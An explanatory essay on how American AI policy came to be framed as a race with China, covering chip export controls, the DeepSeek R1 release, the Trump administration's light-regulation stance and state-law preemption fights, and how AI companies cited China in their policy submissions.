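# The race with China in American AI policy, and whether the United States can keep its lead

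## How AI policy came to be described as a race with China

American politicians and technology companies often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China that one of them will win. They use this race framing to argue for spending public money on chip factories, ending sales of advanced chips to China, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, and regulating AI companies lightly. If losing to China would be a disaster, anything that slows American companies seems hard to justify. The framing therefore affects efforts to protect the climate, because AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or loss of human control. It took its present form between 2017 and January 2025, under presidents of both parties.

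### The technology and the companies

The race is mostly about general-purpose AI models, programs that can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks for a user. A developer builds one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights", and changing those numbers until the program predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the models that qualify change every few months.

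Training and running a model both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A government can stop chips at the border, while research ideas spread abroad through published papers. The United States has therefore relied mainly on export controls in the race, which are rules that restrict the sale or remote use abroad of advanced chips, chip-making equipment or models.

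A developer short of compute can still make considerable progress by building on other companies' models. One way is to adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without paying for the original training. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* reported that in early 2024 many Chinese companies were doing this with Llama, a model family from the American company Meta. Another way is distillation, which means training one model on the answers that another, usually stronger, model gives to a large number of questions. This works even when the other model's owner keeps its weights secret, and American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing it without permission.

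The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). In China they are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). The Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

### From Beijing's plan to the chip controls

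In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the plan into English in *Full Translation*. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and observed that the major developed countries were already treating it as a matter of national competitiveness and security. It wanted China's AI to keep pace with advanced levels abroad by 2020 and some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 it wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council conceded that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. It also wanted the first AI laws, and the means of assessing AI security, in place by 2025.

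Of the three goals, Americans remember the one for 2030, but paraphrases of it vary in strength. None of the three mentions the United States. A short English item in the state-run China Daily, *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), gave the aim as becoming "one of the major" AI centres. American readers generally took the stronger version. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a 2025 OpenAI submission to the US government that warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

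Washington's first full statement of the race came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which delivered its final report in March 2021. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members (The Washington Times, 2021). Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Americans that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they considered an AI peer in many areas and the leader in some applications. They took seriously what they called China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade.

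They gave several reasons for this. Military rivals were building AI into their forces. China was using AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad, which made the contest one of values as well. And the United States no longer manufactured the most advanced chips, the vast majority of which came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China. They mostly recommended more money and people, including $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. The commissioners included senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, companies with an obvious interest in federal AI spending. Their findings shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the industry was involved from the start.

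The commission was more careful than the slogan that remained in use. NSCAI's *Final Report* said that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". It also said that the United States could compete without ending joint research with China or cutting off all trade in technology, a passage that Klein highlighted in the *South China Morning Post*.

Until September 2022, American policymakers mainly invoked the race with China to argue that the United States should move faster. That month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also argued for holding China back. American policy on sensitive technology had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country must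 keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as three families of technology in which leadership was a national security imperative.

The rules followed three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China the most advanced computing chips, or items for use in Chinese supercomputers. They also covered chipmaking machinery. The US government would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making advanced logic chips, at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and Americans could no longer help such factories without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using these chips for advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction,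 and for faster military decisions. One of the agency's officials also justified them by citing China's aim, set out in its 2017 plan, to become "a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the policy as a new approach to "technology containment". The Biden administration tightened the controls in late 2023, and the Trump administration has changed them several times since.

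Beijing responded by treating AI as a race too. Its first reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had been to regulate, and companies at one point had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before they could offer a model to the public. The Wall Street Journal, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that tighter US export controls in 2023 convinced officials that Chinese developers needed more help. Fearing that China would lose, regulators simplified the approval process before similar fears led the United States to loosen its own rules. Local governments offered subsidised computing power, and in the spring of 2024 ten government agencies called one leading AI company in a single month to urge it to build Chinese models.

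### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model named R1. Bernama's *Trump Says Chinese AI App DeepSeek Should Be 'A Wakeup Call'* (2025) noted that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer backed DeepSeek. R1 was an open-weight model, and it performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading model for reasoning through problems step by step. Data Center Dynamics reported DeepSeek's claim that it had used a comparatively small number of less powerful chips. The widely remembered price of $5.6 million was DeepSeek's own figure, and Quartz reported that it was for a model the company had released in December 2024.

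A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, which erased $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street up to then. The Nasdaq index, heavy with technology companies, fell 3.1%. By that day DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Estimates of the total loss vary. Meyer (2025), writing in *Fortune*, put it at over $1 trillion, and Data Center Dynamics at as much as $2 trillion. American AI companies had been telling investors that ever larger data centres would keep them ahead, and R1 made that doubtful. The fall therefore shows that investors had changed their minds about how many chips the world would buy, but it is weak evidence about which country had the better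 models.

Trump told House Republicans in Florida that evening that the release was a "wake-up call" for American industry, which should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Days before, he had announced a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Quartz quoted him calling a cheaper method positive, since companies could spend less and reach the same result, and the conservative site Townhall quoted his promise that American technology companies would "dominate the future". He also linked the contest to regulation, saying in remarks that appear in The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’* that he had revoked Biden's AI rules the week before so that companies could concentrate on their work again.

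In China, Premier Li Qiang reportedly told officials that the country finally had a model to be proud of, and about a month after the release Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, along with other executives. DeepSeek was a hedge fund's AI laboratory and had not relied heavily on state money, but both governments treated its work as a national achievement.

### A framing that both parties share

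The idea that America must lead in AI predates Trump's second term and DeepSeek's R1. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 was released, Biden said of AI in a foreign policy speech at the State Department that "we are in the lead and we must stay in the lead" (Biden and Blinken 2025, *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken*). The same day, his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, defended new export rules on AI chips as critical to American leadership, though their final form would be up to Trump (Fortune 2025). Two days later, in his farewell address, Biden was blunter: "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of A.I." (Biden 2025, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden shared was that the United States must either keep its advantage or face a world under Chinese domination.

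Biden and Trump drew different policies from the idea of a race with China. In his farewell address, Biden said that without safeguards AI could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and security, and he warned of a "tech-industrial complex" with too much power. He also did not rank AI above climate change. Michigan Public (2025) reported that these were the two areas in which he asked his successor to carry on his work. At the State Department he had called climate change the greatest existential threat to humanity and described clean energy as another contest that the United States must win against China. Trump saw Biden's AI rules as a handicap and wanted to remove them.

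The premise of a race with China does not by itself settle what to do about safety or the climate. The NSCAI used it to ask for public investment, Biden used it to support export controls and clean energy, and Trump used it to support deregulation. Abiri, a law professor who opposes this last use, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

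### What "winning" can mean

People who agree that the United States must win often mean different things by winning. The most familiar goal is to have the best model. Analysts can measure this with tests and usually express the result as a lag, the time between a US model reaching a capability level and the first Chinese model reaching it. The length of the current lag is disputed. Keeping this lead requires constantly releasing better models, because each one loses its advantage once a rival matches it.

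David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning differently on a podcast: "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". By a tech stack he meant the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. On this view, winning means having the most widely used technology, so diffusion, the spread of AI into use across firms, government and the military, matters more than a few points on a test. A cheap open-weight model can therefore win without being the best.

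The chip controls are meant to secure a military advantage. Sacks, too, expected future armies to consist of drones and robots that run on AI. But having the best AI model does not by itself give a country the best army. Schmidt and Work complained in 2021 that the US government was far from ready to use AI, and said the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be ready by 2025.

Another possible prize is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. If the leading country's models did much of the work of building the next ones, a small head start could grow instead of closing. The Wall Street Journal's reporters wrote that AI with this ability could bring the country that controls it "unshakable" scientific, economic and military superiority. This is the only one of the four prizes with something like a finishing line, and the one that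 makes a lead of a few months seem worth great sacrifices. The argument assumes that the speed-up would last, that the country behind could not catch up by copying or stealing, and that the leader could control what it had built, all of which are open to dispute.

People who want America to win the race can disagree about policy because they have different ideas of what winning means. If an American company wants to sell advanced chips to China, for example, someone who cares most about how widely American technology is used may favor the sale, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on that technology and pays for the next generation of chips. Someone who cares about reaching self-improving AI first may oppose it, because it gives China the input it most lacks.

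Four positions on the race now compete in American policy. The Trump administration and much of the industry hold that the United States should build as fast as it can and keep regulation light. Others would deny China advanced chips to protect the American lead, and use that lead to make AI safe. A third group thinks the race is misdescribed, because China's leaders are pursuing different goals from the ones Washington attributes to them. A fourth group accepts that the race is real and dangerous, and wants the two governments to limit it by agreement.

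## The Trump administration's case for building first and regulating lightly

President Trump and his officials want American companies to develop AI as fast as they can, under few binding rules, because they believe a slowdown would hand the technology to China. They have held this position since the first week of Trump's second term, though they have added several voluntary checks. After his party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trump said he did not mind guardrails. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

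### How the argument runs

The administration's case starts from the belief that the leader in AI will gain lasting economic and military power. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025 the White House published its main strategy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In its introduction, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that "the AI race is America's to win". Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", a line quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global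 Dominance*.

Officials add that China will not hold back. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2026, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He also said that China "has no guardrails", though in September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

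China does have guardrails, including an approval process for new models. But its regulators simplified that process because they feared China was falling behind, which suggests that Beijing may not keep rules it thinks could make it lose the race. Trump's officials conclude that American restraint would be wasted. The same episode could equally mean that Chinese caution depends in part on how fast the United States moves.

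Vice President JD Vance told governments at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building, and mentioned power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss safety concerns altogether, but he wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity. He also gave a reason unrelated to China for being suspicious of safety rules, saying that a large established company may ask for them because they will hurt its smaller competitors.

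If all this is right, moving quickly makes AI safer. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does, and it is safer for American companies to build it first than for companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Trump made a similar argument in Ireland on 13 September 2026, saying that winning would help to address the technology's risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would be a national security threat. Officials also put winning ahead of other goals, and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has called losing the AI race a greater danger than climate change.

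The Action Plan was more cautious than these slogans. It recommended federal research into how AI models work and how to control them. It also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, check frontier models for national security risks. But it recommended limiting federal AI funding to states whose rules it considered burdensome. So from the summer of 2025 the administration accepted that the government should look for dangers in the models, but opposed most attempts to make companies address them.

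### Whether a country can win AI once and for all

In Ireland Trump said twice that whoever wins in AI wins, which implies that the contest will end. He told Fox News that AI was bigger than the internet and "probably" bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Both comparisons suggest the main objection to his view, that an early lead may not last. Britain industrialised first, but the United States and Germany caught up within about a century. American companies profited enormously from the internet, but China built its own platforms. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries became economic leaders by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that inventing them first mattered less. Leads in AI have also been short so far, since DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 within months.

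Supporters of the administration make a serious argument that recursive self-improvement could let a small lead in AI grow, which would set it apart from steam and electricity. Trump now calls the technology "super intelligence", and only a machine of that kind would justify the phrase "whoever wins AI wins". Supporters also argue that even without runaway improvement, a temporary advantage in cyberattack or weapons might let one country do lasting damage to the other, and the United States would not want to be behind at that moment.

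Neither reply fits well with light regulation. Self-improving AI would also leave people the least time to notice that a system had escaped their control, so anyone who uses it to argue for light regulation has to take superintelligence very seriously as a source of power and much less seriously as a danger. Trump does roughly this when he calls the risk exaggerated. If the worry is instead temporary advantages, the race never ends, because there will always be a next model on which the United States could fall behind. It then makes little sense to wait for victory before dealing with the risks.

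Sacks's definition of winning, a world that runs on American technology, avoids some of these difficulties, since a country can pursue adoption for decades. But companies and governments choose AI products on price and reliability as well as ability. Auditing the few largest American developers seems unlikely to drive many customers away, and it might reassure some. The administration's case against safety rules therefore depends heavily on the idea of a single decisive win, which its officials have asserted more often than they have defended.

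### The fight over state laws

Congress has written few rules for AI, so state legislatures have written their own, with California, Colorado and Illinois among the most active. The administration has spent much of its effort on preemption, which means using federal law or action to override or block state laws. The argument for preemption here is about competitiveness. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May 2026 of "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" at a critical time for American AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. This is a good reason to have one national rule, but it doesn't settle how strict that rule should be.

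Republicans first tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the race with China had not persuaded enough Republicans to stop their own states from regulating AI. A later attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

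Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks to prepare a federal law to replace them. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states with AI laws that it considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order. Democrats and some of Trump's MAGA supporters opposed it, Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A president can sue states and withhold some money, but the power to override their laws lies mainly with Congress.

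In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework's aims include federal preemption of state laws and no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI laws. The same month the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn proposed narrower preemption. *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, on the law site Mondaq, explained that her draft would override state laws only where they conflicted with its provisions.

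The most substantial proposal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Independent auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Companies would have to report dangerous incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, and could face fines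 of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Unions, consumer advocates and a formal House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, mainly because of what the states would lose. But the draft shows that at least one prominent Republican did not think binding audits would make the United States lose the race. A company that wants a single national standard may also be willing to accept audits to get one.

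### National security in a copyright case

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department used the race argument to back OpenAI in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper accuses the companies of training ChatGPT on millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI relies on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. The government appears never to have taken a side in the AI copyright cases before, and its brief does not bind the court, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*.

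The department's lawyers argued that AI is becoming critical to national security and that foreign adversaries want the same capabilities. They wrote in the brief that rules making it much harder to build an American AI industry therefore "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered" (The Intercept, *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). They also argued that a ruling for the Times would reduce competition, because only the largest technology companies could afford licences. Vance made a similar point about rules that help established companies.

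The lawyers' evidence on security is thin. They cited a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. That warning concerned the military's use of AI, so it is little help in judging what licences would cost developers. The lawyers took no position on whether paid licensing would be feasible or would threaten the industry's existence. They claimed only that it would "at least hamper innovation" and disadvantage American companies against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

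The New York Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work they had taken (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The administration's brief also surprised key federal agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. The race argument in this case could be made against almost any rule that costs an AI company money, since the expense makes the company a little weaker against foreign rivals. If that were enough to defeat a rule, very little regulation would survive.

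### Voluntary checks

The administration was building a system of voluntary rules while it fought binding ones. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity, according to a machine-written summary, AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

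Outsiders could not easily judge how the reviews worked. In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that the public must be able to oversee such reviews.

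On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The next day, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings.

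Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI executives that they could slow down on their own by agreeing not to build superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because a voluntary slowdown would give China the same opening as a mandatory one. He may have meant only to question their sincerity.

Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In a telephone call to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, he dismissed the fear that AI would take over, saying "The whole thing is a hoax," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Yet he told Fox News that his administration did have guardrails, citing its decision to bar Anthropic from government contracts as an example. A federal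 judge had ruled in late August that the ban was illegal.

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called the accord morally binding. The Czech technology site SMARTmania pointed out in *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc* that it has no legal force and sets out no consequences for a company that breaks it.

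The accord complicates the claim that rules slow the leader. If outside audits slow companies down, the White House has just asked six of the most important American AI firms to slow down, and if they don't, it is less clear what the United States would lose by requiring them. The administration could answer that a company can drop a voluntary commitment as soon as it becomes too burdensome, whereas Congress may take years to repair a bad law. This is a reasonable worry when the technology is changing so fast. But a company is most likely to abandon a burdensome commitment when it is under commercial pressure, which is when an audit would be most useful.

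### After the midterm elections

On 6 November 2026, three days after the Republicans' defeat, Ross Douthat of *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether he would work with Democrats if they wanted to write AI oversight into law. Trump said he absolutely would. He said he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026).

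This was a real change of tone from September, though he committed to no particular rule. In *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, an article for a French technology site, Vincent Lautier joked that the only guardrails Trump doesn't mind are the ones nobody has written yet. Trump's own estimate of the American lead leaves some room for guardrails. He told Douthat that China was a year behind, though others dispute this. If he is right, a rule that delayed American models by a month or two would still leave the United States well ahead. Trump did not say how much of the lead he would give up for safety, so his condition could justify almost any rule or none.

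Douthat also asked Trump whether he thought the race made the risk worth taking or thought the risk was not real. Trump answered that it was "not nearly as real" as people say. These are different defences of the same policy, because someone who thinks the danger is serious but worth accepting should still want to reduce it where that would barely slow development, while someone who thinks it is mostly imaginary has no reason to. The administration uses both defences, which helps to explain why it tests models for dangerous abilities while its president calls the fears a hoax.

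When asked who manages the risk, Trump named the Justice Department. He told Douthat that it had learned of somebody "doing something bad with AI" and had warned them to "get ready to go to jail". He agreed that the person led one of the big AI companies but would not name them. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, and no prosecution is publicly known. If it is true, the administration has used a harsher method than anything in the House draft, without telling other companies what conduct to avoid. Businesses usually complain that regulation is costly and unpredictable, but a private threat of prison is far less predictable than a published rule with a fixed fine.

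The administration has been inconsistent about China as well. In December 2025, the month Trump moved against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In September 2026 it agreed to hold talks on AI with Beijing. Officials can defend both decisions, but less easily if China is a rival that will exploit every advantage and never restrain itself.

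The next Congress will decide how much of this approach to keep. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

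Democrats cannot pass such a bill alone. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and much further from the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto, so Trump may have to show whether he meant what he told Douthat. States can act without him. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments in November, so states will probably pass more of the laws that the administration has tried to stop since 2025.

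## How AI companies use the China argument

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all replied in March, within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1. Their replies show what the companies wanted from Washington and how much of it they justified by citing China. They broadly agreed about copyright but disagreed about chips and open-weight models, and companies on both sides of those disagreements cited China.

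### Copyright and state laws

OpenAI relied on the China argument the most. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) warned that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that Chinese developers will train their models on copyrighted work whatever American law says, and that if American companies could not do the same under fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules and to follow American lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". The Justice Department did so about eighteen months later, filing a brief that supported OpenAI against the New York Times with much the same argument. OpenAI's letter may not have influenced the brief.

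The argument leaves out the option of American companies paying for the work. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if it had to license data. (Platformer's author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and that he co-hosted a podcast at the New York Times.) More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences, as every other industry does.

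AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes all four companies, raised a more practical objection to licensing. It argued that a compulsory licensing scheme would have to pay royalties on billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. That could be a serious burden, but it would be the same whether or not China had an AI industry.

Google and Meta also wanted the law to treat training as fair use, and Meta asked Trump to settle the matter by executive order. Anthropic's own letter did not raise copyright, but the company belonged to AI Progress, which urged policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and warned that China was considering copyright laws friendlier to developers.

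OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. It claimed that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This argument is somewhat convincing for open-weight models, which people can download without dealing with the Chinese company that made them, but less so for services that Chinese companies sell to American customers.

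OpenAI proposed that companies joining a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. The government would test models and share intelligence about threats. OpenAI's example of a state rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had already vetoed. The company acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state rules would take an act of Congress.

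Google also asked for federal preemption of state AI rules, but it relied little on China to make the case. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow development and that developers should not bear responsibility when customers misuse their models. It named China only in a passage on patents, where it warned that foreign owners of wrongly granted American patents could use them to obstruct American companies. Companies have ordinary business reasons to want one light set of national rules.

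Anthropic was the exception. It did not ask for preemption of state AI laws, and it said the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test their systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to build its own testing capacity first, so that officials could judge that evidence.

### Energy

Anthropic made the largest request for power. It predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. It warned that without this power, American developers might have to move work to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, and it emphasized this danger more than a Chinese victory. The articles it cited were about the Middle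 East.

OpenAI asked for "AI Economic Zones" where projects such as solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors would get faster permits. Projects in the zones could also get exemptions from federal environmental review, including a national security waiver "given the global competition for AI leadership". Google called energy the core near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It asked for faster permits and more transmission lines but did not ask for a waiver.

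The industry got much of what it wanted from this part of the consultation. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's commitment to faster permits and noted that many of its recommendations matched the company's own. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy.

The China argument is sounder for electricity than for copyright, because AI companies cannot run their chips without power. But they would have wanted cheap and plentiful power even without competition from China.

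### Chips and open models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued what became known as the diffusion rule. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and some model weights worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the bottom one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wanted something different from the rule.

OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one and removing the limits on how much computing power they could buy. In return, those countries would commit to democratic principles for AI, and the United States would coordinate bans on Chinese infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. OpenAI called this "winning diffusion". The plan would also have enlarged OpenAI's market.

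Google supported the rule's national security goals but said it imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which Google is one of the largest.

Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports. At the time, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a government review, and Anthropic recommended a lower limit because of the risk of smuggling. It also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce the rules, and wanted high-risk countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before they could host very large data centres. It asked the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers now improve models partly by having them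 produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly helps to build better models as well as run them.

Meta devoted most of its reply to open models, which it called "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It said export controls on these models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible.

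Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. It had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic admitted that R1's abilities did not threaten national security, but it wanted the government to be able to test future models.

Within two months, American companies had used one Chinese model to argue for looser copyright rules, protection of open models and more government testing. One event can bear on several policies, but Platformer reasonably observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify requests they had made before it was widely known. The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* described an earlier submission in which Meta warned the Commerce Department that limits on open models would let other countries take the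 lead.

Until R1, Chinese use of American open models had mostly helped those who wanted to restrict such models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) explained that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee then cited the need to keep American AI out of China's hands in support of a bill that could have effectively stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models. Two months after the Reuters report, R1 allowed Meta to reply that China now had a strong open model of its own.

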